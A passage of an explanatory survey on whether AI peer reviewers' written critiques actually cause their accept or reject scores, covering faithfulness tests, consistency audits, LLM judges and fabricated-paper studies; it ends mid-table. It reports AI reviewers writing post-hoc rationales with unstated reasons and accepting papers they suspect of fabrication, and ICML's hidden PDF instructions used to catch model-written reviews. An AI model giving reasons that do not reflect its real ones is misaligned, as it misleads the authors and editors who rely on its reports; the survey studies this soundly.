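# Whether AI reviewers' written critiques drive their accept or reject scores

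## What it means for a critique to drive a score

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. A reviewer reads the paper or proposal and returns a written critique and usually a numerical score. Editors, conference chairs or funding panels then weigh the critiques, compare the scores with some threshold, and accept or reject the work. Language models now do some of this reviewing. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that returns a critique, a score or both.

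An author who reads "the baselines are weak" above a 3 out of 10 will assume that the weak baselines caused the low score. Nobody can check this by reading the review more closely. The weak baselines may have lowered the score, or the reviewer may have settled on a 3 for some other reason and then looked for something to write.

### What an AI review contains

The 2026 review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is fairly typical (reproduced in Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Reviewers write a summary, discuss strengths and weaknesses, rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, ask the authors questions, and then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). AI reviewers in experiments fill in similar forms. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues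 (2026) had six models write strengths, weaknesses and suggestions and give an overall rating from 1 to 10, with 4.5 as the line between rejection and acceptance.

A language model produces all of this as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each on the basis of the prompt and whatever it has already written. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgment, has the standard formula, in which x is the prompt, z the whole output and z_t its t-th token:

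p(z | x) = ∏ p(z_t | x, z_<t)

The critique can therefore influence the score only if the model writes it first. Call the paper P, the critique C and the score S. A model that writes the critique first draws C from p(C | P) and then S from p(S | P, C). A model that writes the score first draws S from p(S | P), which does not depend on C, and then draws C from p(C | P, S).

Researchers prompt models to give the critique and the score in either order. The prompt in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) puts a justification paragraph before the final score, while one in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires the verdict before the explanation. A dialogue-grading prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the model to form a rationale and then assign a score, but its one line of output must begin with the score.

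However, many current models reason at length before they write either the critique or the score, so the order in which the two appear is weaker evidence of whether the critique drove the score than it seems. The model may have reasoned for pages before giving a score at the top of the review, or it may have settled on a score during that reasoning and then written the critique first.

### Where AI reviewers are in use

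The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence was the first to deploy AI reviewing at full conference scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which wrote one labelled review for each of 22,977 papers. The organisers deliberately left out scores and recommendations, so the reviews could affect a verdict only by influencing the people who read them. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation. Other venues are trying narrower roles. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is using an AI reviewer to assess soundness, and the language-processing conference EMNLP is showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human ones.

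Rules on human reviewers' use of AI models vary widely. Some conferences ban it. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers polish their own text with AI tools but forbids them from sharing the manuscript with those tools. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose their use of a model and holds them responsible for whatever it wrote.

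ICML 2026 ran two review policies at once and enforced the stricter one. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers caught 795 reviews this way, written by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review in return for submitting. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions.

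The trap caught mainly people who pasted a model's output straight into the form. In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated. Recent conference reviews are therefore not a purely human standard, and in some of them a model may have written the critique while a person picked the score.

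### Consistency, faithfulness and correctness

A critique and its score are consistent if they agree, regardless of what caused either. A simple measure of consistency is the correlation corr(T(C), S), where S is the score and T(C) is the tone of the critique C, such as the share of its comments that are positive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used that share and found a correlation of 0.81 with the overall rating. Inconsistency is often an ignored concern, where the critique identifies a serious problem but the score does not reflect it. Human reviewers do this too, and ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* include a step in which reviewers check that their scores match their text.

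Faithfulness is a stronger property. A critique is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the score. It fails when it leaves out something that moved the score, which is an unstated reason. It fails more thoroughly when the whole critique is a post-hoc rationale, written to justify a score the reviewer chose for other reasons. Models can write such text on request. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a procedure that gives a model a question and its answer and has it generate the reasoning in between. A careful reader can spot an ignored concern in the text, but finding an unstated reason usually takes an experiment.

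A criticism can be correct about a paper without affecting the reviewer's score. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if the problem it raised existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientists then judged whether it mattered and whether the evidence was sufficient. On all three criteria together, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, 60.0% to 48.2%. These ratings don't show whether any of the criticisms would have changed a score.

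### Three causal pictures

Suppose critiques and scores agree closely. There are three simple ways for that to happen.

- The critique produces the score (C → S). The reviewer lists the problems, weighs them and arrives at a number.
- The score produces the critique (S → C). The reviewer has a number and writes text to suit it.
- Something else produces both (C ← U → S). A polished paper, say, draws both warmer comments and a higher number, with no traffic between the two.

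All three can yield the same correlation. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) makes the general point: different causal structures can fit the same observations, and interventions tell them apart. The quantity of interest here is the change in the expected score when an experimenter changes the critique and nothing else:

E[S | do(C = c′)] − E[S | do(C = c)]

E is the average over many runs, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes in the data.

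Critiques can predict scores perfectly without affecting them. Suppose a reviewer looks only at the polish of the abstract, giving polished papers an 8 and rough ones a 3. It then writes a critique listing one weakness for each 8 and four for each 3. If it reviews ten papers, half of them polished, the number of weaknesses predicts the score perfectly, and reviews with one weakness average five points more than reviews with four. But if we replace the critiques so that all ten list one weakness, the scores are still five 8s and five 3s, with a mean of 5.5. The mean is also 5.5 if all ten list four weaknesses. The difference is zero because the weaknesses didn't cause any of the scores. The weaknesses could still all be true of their papers, so a reviewer can be consistent and correct while being entirely unfaithful.

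In the toy case, the score drives the critique. If an experimenter changes the score from 3 to 8 before the reviewer starts writing, the critique lists one weakness instead of four. If the reviewer had drawn both the score and the weaknesses directly from the abstract, the critique would still list all four after the change.

An experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues resembles the third picture. They rewrote 504 ICLR submissions in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions not to change the science. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one, while the reverse happened for 2.8%. Critiques of the confident versions were also kinder about methodology, theory and contribution. Wording therefore affected both the critiques and the scores, and similar influences may explain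 some of the 0.81 correlation. The experiment doesn't show whether the confident prose affected the scores through the critiques or independently of them. The hedged versions were also rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words against 1.5 in the originals, and they did somewhat worse on an automatic check of factual consistency. Some reviewers may have read them as making weaker claims.

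Real models probably do not fit any one picture. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, sorted models' reasoning on mathematics and logic problems into similar structures. They concluded that a model most likely mixes reasoning towards an answer with explaining one it already has, in proportions that vary with the model and the task.

If the formula gives zero, the critique didn't affect the score, but it may still describe the model's reasons accurately. Suppose a model finds a broken proof in its visible reasoning, settles on a 3 because of it, and then writes a critique about the broken proof. Editing that critique will not change the score, even though the critique gives the true reason for it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found almost no association in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, between how well the written reasoning matched the model's internal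 concepts and how much it affected the answer. Across three sets of questions, the association ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### What an experimenter can change

An experimenter has four things to work with.

| What changes | What a response shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, for instance by adding a planted flaw | The score is sensitive to the quality of the work | Whether the written criticism carried the effect |
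| An irrelevant cue, such as the author's university | Something other than merit moves the score | Whether the cue acted directly or by colouring the critique |
| The score, fixed before the critique exists | The critique bends to fit a number | Whether the reviewer does the same with a number of its own |
| The critique, with the paper left alone | The score depends on the text | Whether the original text gave the real reasons |

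Experiments on the last two are rarer; *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), for example, supplies the model with a score. Experiments with cues are easy to run but also easy to overinterpret. If a university's name raises the score and the critique never mentions it, the score has an unstated reason, but the critique may still have affected it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can influence a model's answer by shaping its written reasoning, even if the model never mentions the hint. Similarly, a famous university's name might lead the reviewer to write more charitably about a paper's experiments, and that part of the critique might then raise the score.

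Noise also affects all four. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review the same ten papers ten times, the ratings for a given paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A one-point difference in a single before-and-after pair may therefore be noise.

### From flaw to score

A planted flaw has to get through two links before it can lower a score. The reviewer must notice it, and then must give it weight. If an unnoticed flaw has no effect, the average effect is a product:

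average drop in score = chance of noticing × average drop once noticed

A reviewer that notices 30% of flaws and takes off two points for each deducts an average of 0.6 points per flaw, and so does one that notices 60% and takes off one point. The two reviewers need different fixes, but the scores alone can't distinguish them. The critiques can help, even if nobody trusts them as explanations of the scores. When a critique mentions a flaw but the score doesn't drop, the reviewer noticed the flaw and failed to deduct points for it. If the critique never mentions the flaw, the reviewer most likely missed it, although it may have noticed the flaw without reporting it.

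Both links fail in practice. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on papers with 145 injected errors. The models caught only a small fraction, and adding a one-sentence instruction to verify roughly doubled the number caught, which suggests that some of the failure was due to lack of effort rather than ability. The AAAI reviews were weaker at weighing problems than at finding them. Biswas and colleagues report that readers found them better than human reviews at identifying technical errors but also more prone to overemphasise minor issues.

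### The human baseline

Human reviewers are a weak standard of comparison for AI reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Human verdicts are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 49.5% in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) uses the 2014 data and attributes half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective differences.

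Some of the 2021 disagreements correspond to the two links. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or close prior work that the other missed. In others, both saw the same limitations but differed over how severe they were. Many more disagreements were over borderline papers. Human verdicts are so noisy that an AI score that differs from the human one is poor evidence about the AI's reasons, so a test of faithfulness has to compare a reviewer with itself before and after a change.

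People can also come up with their stated reasons after a decision is made. Late in the 2021 process, the organisers evened out decisions across the conference. In doing so, they often had area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend a decision on each paper, edit their written recommendations to match the new outcome. The edits were not always thorough. Nine papers seem to have gone from acceptance to rejection this way but kept their old label, "can be bumped down".

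## Audits of whether AI reviews and their scores agree

Researchers can check whether AI critiques and scores are consistent without running an experiment. They compare the critique in each finished review with its score and count the mismatches. Reading thousands of reviews is slow, so they usually have an LLM judge (a language model that grades texts) compare them. The results then depend on what the judge counts as a match.

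### Grading a review for consistency

*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* defines two consistency scales, each worth up to two points. For content consistency, a judge awards one point if the review's tone matches its overall rating and another if the reasons in the text support that rating. For subscore consistency, the judge awards one point if the overall rating is roughly what the separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution would suggest. According to the paper, the other point is for subscores that fit the text, but the published prompt gives the judge only the four ratings. A review that praised a paper's proofs but rated its soundness 1 out of 4 could therefore still get both points.

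The researchers graded only human reviews this way. They marked reviews from ICLR 2024 out of 17 to find good ones to turn into guidelines for AI reviewers. Four points were for consistency and the rest were for length, timing and use of references. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote three checklists, one each from 30 reviews with full marks, 30 middling reviews and 30 poor reviews. Comparing the checklists reveals little about consistency because it made up so little of the score.

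The main experiment tested how closely AI scores matched human ones. Three open-weight models rated 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers from 1 to 10 under various guidelines. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures how far the AI scores typically were from the average human rating, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Guidelines | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
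| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| NeurIPS, official text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten as instructions | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Checklist from the best human reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Same checklist, with a points rubric | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

The official NeurIPS guidelines worked best for all three models. When ChatGPT rewrote them as bullet-point instructions, much of the improvement disappeared, although the criteria were supposed to be the same. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers' behaviour, also found that scores depend on the wording of the prompt. It compared each model's ratings under two prompts, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5 reached 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers, while the other models were near or below zero. Prompt wording can therefore affect a score, and a critique is very unlikely to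 mention it.

### When a rubric computes the score

The points rubric in the last row of the table should, in principle, tie the score tightly to the stated reasons. The model answers ten questions about strengths and ten about faults. It adds a point for each strength, subtracts one for each fault, and converts the total t into a score:

score = round(9 × (t + 10) / 20 + 1)

Anyone with the twenty answers can recompute the score, but the researchers did not measure whether the rubric made reviews more consistent. They found that the rubric moved scores further from human ratings in every comparison, with all three models and all three checklists.

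Equal weights are one likely reason the checklists did worse with the rubric. Each answer is worth 0.45 of a point on the final scale, whether it concerns clear writing or a fundamental flaw in the method. A paper with all ten strengths and one fundamental flaw totals 9, which converts to 9.55 and rounds to a perfect 10. In the checklist from the best reviews, two questions in the list of faults are also worded backwards. They ask whether the results support the claims and whether there is enough detail to reproduce the work, so a model that follows the rubric literally subtracts a point for each yes. The other two checklists lack these reversed questions and also did worse with the rubric, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

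The study's only example of an AI review whose text and score disagree is a review of a paper about deep learning on tabular data. Under the official NeurIPS guidelines, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the paper a 6 and listed gaps such as missing code and missing error bars. Under the checklist from poor reviews, the same model gave it an 8 while mentioning unreleased code, limited theoretical justification and uneven results. The study calls the 8 poorly calibrated, but the review with that score also describes the ideas as novel and the experiments as comprehensive, and it treats the problems as slight. The study's prompt for content consistency gives strong praise with minor weaknesses as an example of text that fits an 8, so its judge might well have given this review full marks for consistency.

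### Which concerns the reviewer treats as decisive

Overall tone is a crude summary of a critique, because one serious flaw can outweigh a page of praise. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, compares reviews one concern at a time. The method has three main steps:

1. A language model splits the human reviews, the authors' replies and the area chair's summary into separate concerns. It labels each as fatal, major, moderate or minor, and records whether the area chair treated it as a reason to reject.
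2. A model splits the AI review in the same way, and marks a concern as decisive if the review seems to present it as a reason to reject.
3. A model matches the two lists. Two concerns match exactly if fixing either would fix the other, and partially if this works in only one direction.

Jin applied this to 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, half of them accepted. The human record contained 670 concerns, 79 of them decisive. Jin tested four public systems: a single-prompt reviewer, the reviewer from the automated research system AI Scientist, OpenAIReview, and MARG, in which several model instances work together. The systems ran on Claude Opus, the older GPT-4o, or both.

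The false decisive rate measures how often a system overstates problems in accepted papers:

false decisive rate = (D − E) / A

A is the number of concerns the system raised about accepted papers, and D is the number it treated as decisive. E excludes decisive concerns that the authors had settled with reviewers but that were fair given the PDF the system read, which lacked the fix.

| System and model | Verdicts correct | Correct on accepted papers | Correct on rejected papers | Decisive human concerns found | False decisive rate |
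|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Opus | 50.7% | 2.8% | 98.6% | 68% | 49% |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 65% | 36% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 50.7% | 4.2% | 97.2% | 37% | 55% |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 56.9% | 34.7% | 79.2% | 22% | 37% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 57.6% | 63.9% | 51.4% | 26% | 25% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 60.4% | 79.2% | 41.7% | 31% | 10% |

Three configurations have the same overall accuracy because they rejected almost every paper, and half the papers had actually been rejected. In their critiques, the two configurations on Opus found about two thirds of the concerns that had led to the rejections, whereas AI Scientist on GPT-4o found 37%. OpenAIReview and the single prompt on GPT-4o also had nearly equal overall accuracy, but the single prompt was much more accurate on accepted papers and much less accurate on rejected ones.

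The single-prompt reviewer on Opus treated 49% of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones, so the share hardly changed with the human verdict. In one case, human reviewers had a moderate concern that a measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", and the authors resolved it. The AI reviewer treated the same issue as a fatal flaw. MARG's false decisive rate is low partly because its long lists include many minor points. The rate rises from 10% to 28% when only its three most severe concerns per paper are counted.

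These rates are approximate. Jin assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive flaws, but the NeurIPS committees often disagreed, so some of the AI reviewers' decisive concerns may have been right. The single-prompt reviewer's format also includes a section headed "Potential reasons for rejection", and the extraction step treats that heading as a sign that the concerns under it are decisive. Any paper reviewed in this format will therefore receive some decisive concerns, which may help explain why the two rates are so similar.

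A bigger problem in determining what drives the score is that the labels are not independent of it. AI Scientist's reviewer gives numerical scores and an explicit decision. In Jin's worked example, the extraction model cites the low scores and the decision to reject as grounds for calling a criticism fatal and decisive. If researchers then found that decisive concerns go with rejections, the result would partly reflect how the labels were made. In any case, Jin mostly compares AI concerns with the human decision, which tests the AI's judgment, not whether its critique explains its own verdict.

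Individual cases still show that an accurate verdict and a sound critique do not always go together. OpenAIReview accepted a paper that the conference had also accepted, but its six concerns were all about numbers and notation, and none matched anything in the human record. The single-prompt reviewer discussed that paper's real design weaknesses but wrongly rejected it. AI Scientist's reviewer raised 64% of the human concerns about another accepted paper and still rejected it. Jin attributes that rejection to the reviewer overstating a minor presentation issue and understating a major methodological one, though nobody tested this by changing the critique and rerunning the review.

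### Inferring a verdict from tone

Four of the six configurations gave no explicit verdict, so Jin's pipeline inferred one from the text and chose rejection when the text was ambiguous. To see how much this mattered, Jin had Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro reread 288 reviews, once to judge the tone and once to classify the serious concerns. Fixed rules then turned those concerns into a verdict, and any fatal concern meant rejection.

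The share of accepted papers whose reviews were judged favourable varied widely with the judge and the method. For the single-prompt reviewer on GPT-4o, the original pipeline put it at 62%. Judging by tone, Claude put it at 100% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 92%. Applying the rules, they put it at 46% and 50%, respectively. For the same reviewer on Opus, Claude's figure by tone was 4% and GPT-5.4 Pro's was 42%.

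A human auditor then checked cases where the readings conflicted. Among the 25 with a clear accept or reject reading, the auditor agreed with the rules 84% of the time, with Claude's reading of tone 64% of the time and with GPT-5.4 Pro's 28% of the time. Disputed cases are harder than average, so these figures understate how well tone works overall. But any consistency measure of the form corr(T(C), S) depends on the value assigned to the tone T(C), and two capable judges can disagree about it.

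### Similar scores, different criticisms

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, argue that a review should be judged more by its arguments than by its score. They tested 15 models and reviewing systems on 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. A judge split each review into points, and the researchers measured the share of weaknesses listed by a human reviewer that the AI also found, using whichever human it matched best. The small model Qwen3-8B came closer to human ratings than GPT-5.2, with an average error of 1.03 points against 1.14. But it found only 25% of the weaknesses the human reviewer listed, compared with 42% for GPT-5.2. Human ratings cluster around 5 and 6, so a model can get close to them by predicting a score in that range.

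Li and colleagues also report that models which find more of the weaknesses identified by human reviewers make smaller rating errors, with a correlation of −0.781. This doesn't show that finding the right weaknesses produces the right score, because the correlation is across nine general-purpose models, not individual reviews, and two Llama models with very low recall and very large errors account for much of it. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures weakens to about −0.27.

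Newer models differ in how they use the scoring scale. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. A third were rejected papers, a third posters and a third oral presentations, the most selective category. All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a median score of 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8. None of the models used 0 or 10.

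Human ratings also separated posters from oral papers, with medians of 5.33 and 6.5, but the models' scores did not. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because their ratings are averages over several reviewers, while each model gave a single score and could choose only even numbers. Both human medians would round to 6 on that scale.

It is hard to measure whether AI reviews and their scores agree when the scores barely vary. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two models reading only the text gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to every group of manuscripts, from clear rejections to clear acceptances. Human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. If a reviewer gives nearly every manuscript a 7, there is little variation in its scores for its critiques to predict, even if the critiques vary a great deal.

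AI and human critiques also differ in emphasis. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses into 14 themes and found that the models more often criticized missing baseline comparisons, while humans more often raised computational cost. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that models draw heavily on appendices for their criticisms, but it leaves open whether these criticisms affect the score. A theme that appears often in the critiques may have little effect on the verdict.

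### Whether the judge can be trusted

*Judging a Review by its Cover* tests whether LLM judges respond to the substance of a review or to its polish. The researchers compared 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS with 4,044 language-model rewrites that changed the wording but were meant to preserve every judgment. Human annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they said both versions would give an author equivalent feedback. GPT-5-mini then graded the originals and rewrites on 29 measures from earlier work, such as depth, fairness and constructiveness.

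Grades shifted significantly on 23 of the 29 measures. Only seven passed a separate test for a negligible average shift, which the researchers defined as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. Polished rewrites usually scored higher, with one overall score rising by 5.6 points out of 100. But the rewrites scored lower on a set of measures that compare each review with a human-written one, losing 1.2 points out of 10 for analytical depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures, so using a different judge does not solve the problem.

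None of these measures assesses whether a review's text agrees with its score, so the result applies to consistency audits only by analogy. Still, the most stable measures concerned concrete things, such as the number of actionable insights, and broad impressions tended to change most. Half of the content-consistency scale is a broad impression of tone. If a language model makes a blunt review courteous, a judge may decide that the review's low rating no longer fits, even though the criticisms and the rating are unchanged.

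Judges are more reliable when they have a narrow question with a known answer. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to decide whether a review had identified a particular contradiction inserted into a paper. On papers with no inserted contradiction, o3 correctly answered no 99.9% of the time. When a review had identified the contradiction, o3 recognised this 86.8% of the time. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether a set of weaknesses deserves a 4 or a 6. Human experts can replace the judge, but the work is slow. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on their ratings, or nearly ten minutes on each criticism.

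### What agreement leaves open

Even a perfect judge could not establish faithfulness from finished reviews. For a given paper P, an audit can at most learn how often each critique C appears with each score S. The rules of probability allow that joint distribution to be written in two ways:

p(C | P) × p(S | P, C) = p(S | P) × p(C | P, S)

A reviewer that writes its critique first and bases its score on it can produce any joint distribution of critiques and scores, and so can one that picks its score first and writes a critique to match. Collecting more reviews therefore can't tell the two apart, or rule out a common cause behind both the critique and the score.

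A prompt can also make a review's score and text agree. *TADDLE* (2026), a project on detecting deficient AI reviews, includes a review-writing prompt that instructs the model to make the score reflect the text and to pair negative comments with a relatively low score. A model can comply by adjusting either the score or the text. A review can also pass a consistency check when both are too generous. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), language models rated papers higher than humans did, and some of their critiques were similarly positive. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 44 of 192 human reviews.

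Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it shows that the critique is at best an incomplete explanation of the score. The reviewer may have ignored a concern, had an unstated reason, or given a flaw less weight than the reader would. That last possibility makes many mismatches debatable, as with the 8 for the tabular-data paper. It is a much less plausible explanation when a reviewer suspects that the data are fabricated and still recommends acceptance.

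## Reviewers that suspect fabrication and still recommend acceptance

AI reviewers sometimes give good scores to papers they suspect of misconduct. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write machine learning papers with invented results. Three AI reviewers (OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored the papers from the text alone, without code or data. GPT-5 also judged whether each critique raised a concern about research integrity, and a reviewer that raised one counted as having flagged the paper. If a reviewer flags a paper but still gives it an acceptance-level score, the researchers call this a concern-acceptance conflict.

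*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) set a threshold for acceptance by having the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 out of 10 on the panel's average score came closest to reproducing the conference's 31.73% acceptance rate that year. At this threshold, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on which of six sets they came from. Lowering the threshold to 6.667 raises the top figure to 82%. The paper notes that these are the decisions of AI reviewers, and that no conference accepted papers at that rate.

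### How many papers the conflict rates rest on

The conflict rate is the share of flagged papers that still got an acceptance-level score. Jiang and colleagues report it for each reviewer on each set of papers, but only as percentages, so the counts in this table are inferred from those.

| Reviewer | Conflict rate, by set | Flagged papers per set (inferred) | All six sets together (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
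| o3 | 26 to 52% | 22 to 44 | 61 of 179 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 50 to 100% | 2 to 7 | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 to 75% | 1 to 7 | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The paper totals are inferred from the percentages. On one set, o3 flagged 50.6% of papers, o4-mini 5.7% and GPT-4.1 8.0%. These rates match 44, 5 and 7 papers out of 87, whereas a total of 100 couldn't produce either of the first two. The rates on the other sets fit totals of 85 to 88 papers. Two of the 18 conflict rates don't correspond exactly to a whole number of papers, so the counts may be slightly off.

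Each set should have contained 100 papers, because Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), an automated check by the conference that first accepted the study, describes code that produces four papers on each of 25 topics. The acceptance rates fit 99 or 100 papers per set, so 12 to 15 papers in each seem to have scores but no flag data. The audit notes that the submission lacked the raw results and the code for judging integrity concerns, which makes this gap hard to investigate.

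The most extreme rates are based on the fewest papers. o4-mini gave acceptance-level scores to 100% of the papers it flagged in three of the six sets, but it flagged only four, two and five papers in those sets. A 95% confidence interval for two out of two runs from 16% to 100%. GPT-4.1's 0% is based on a single paper. Only o3 flagged enough papers for its individual rates to be informative, and about a third of the papers it flagged still got a 7 or higher.

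### The missing comparison

The conflict rate would be the same whether or not o3 scored the papers it flagged lower than the rest. If o3 also gave a 7 or higher to a third of the papers it did not flag, its integrity concerns would have made no difference visible in the averages. If it gave a 7 or higher to three quarters of the unflagged papers, its concerns would have been associated with a large drop in its scores.

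The missing figure could be worked out from o3's overall acceptance rate. Let a be the share of all papers to which a reviewer gave an acceptance-level score, f the share it flagged, and c its conflict rate. The acceptance rate u for unflagged papers is then:

u = (a − f × c) / (1 − f)

o3 flags about 35% of papers for suspected fabrication and recommends accepting about 34% of those. If it accepts 34% of all papers, it accepts unflagged papers at the same rate as flagged ones. If it accepts 60% of all papers, it accepts 74% of unflagged ones, so flagged papers are less than half as likely to be accepted as unflagged papers. But Jiang and colleagues report acceptance rates only for the panel as a whole, and their appendices don't give rates for individual reviewers or for unflagged papers.

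In the published histograms, o4-mini scored papers higher than the other two reviewers did, with more of its scores at 7 or above. The threshold of 7 was chosen to suit the panel's average, so it is lenient for o4-mini, and part of its 81% conflict rate may reflect how readily it gives a 7. GPT-4.1's scores cluster around 6 and 7, so a one-point deduction would often put a paper below the threshold, yet half the papers it flagged still met it.

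Even a full set of acceptance rates would only show a correlation. Other weaknesses in the flagged papers might have lowered their scores, or the feature that aroused suspicion might also have impressed the reviewer.

### Asking reviewers to check for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tested whether telling reviewers to look for fabrication would help, using 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and 50 papers they had fabricated. Each reviewer had to write the usual review, label the paper as fabricated or not, and quote passages as evidence.

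| Result on the 100 papers | Ordinary review | Review with a fabrication check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reviewer | 57.3% | 86.0% |
| Flagged by o3 | 50.6% | 84.0% |
| Flagged by o4-mini | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Flagged by GPT-4.1 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Accepted, threshold of 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Accepted, threshold of 6.667 | 37.0% | 58.0% |

When asked to check for fabrication, reviewers flagged and accepted far more papers. The researchers conclude that the integrity signal is only weakly coupled to the score. That may be right, but the experiment cannot establish it, mainly because the acceptance figures combine real and fabricated papers. The 44 papers accepted after the change could all be real or all be fabricated. If they were all real, the check would have been useful, perhaps by reassuring reviewers about honest work. The totals do show that asking for a check did not make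 the panel stricter overall.

Chance may account for part of the rise from 28 to 44 acceptances. The panel had accepted roughly 32% of real submissions and 32% to 67% of fabricated ones, so an even mix should produce between 32 and 49 acceptances. The 28 from ordinary reviews is somewhat below that range, and 44 is within it.

Nearly all the extra flags also came from o3, while acceptance depended on the average of all three reviewers' scores. If o3 suspects fabrication and gives a paper 3, and the other two each give it 9, the average is 7 and the panel accepts it, although no reviewer both flagged the paper and scored it highly. Something like this may have happened here, since o4-mini and GPT-4.1 almost never labelled a paper as fabricated and might have scored papers more generously after clearing them.

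Adding more reviewers would not necessarily help. The study proves that averaging makes a panel's verdicts more stable. For M independent reviewers, the chance that noise flips a verdict is at most:

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Here γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores. The bound shrinks as M grows, so a larger panel more reliably reaches the verdict its reviewers would reach on average, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the reviewers tend to overrate fabricated papers, a larger panel will accept those papers more reliably.

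### What a flag is worth

A reviewer might be right to give its own suspicions little weight if they are usually wrong. The table below gives the shares of fabricated papers and of real papers that each reviewer labelled as fabricated, both when it checked for fabrication as part of a review and when that was its only task.

| Reviewer | Check within a review: fabricated papers | Check within a review: real papers | Check alone: fabricated papers | Check alone: real papers |
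|---|---|---|---|---|
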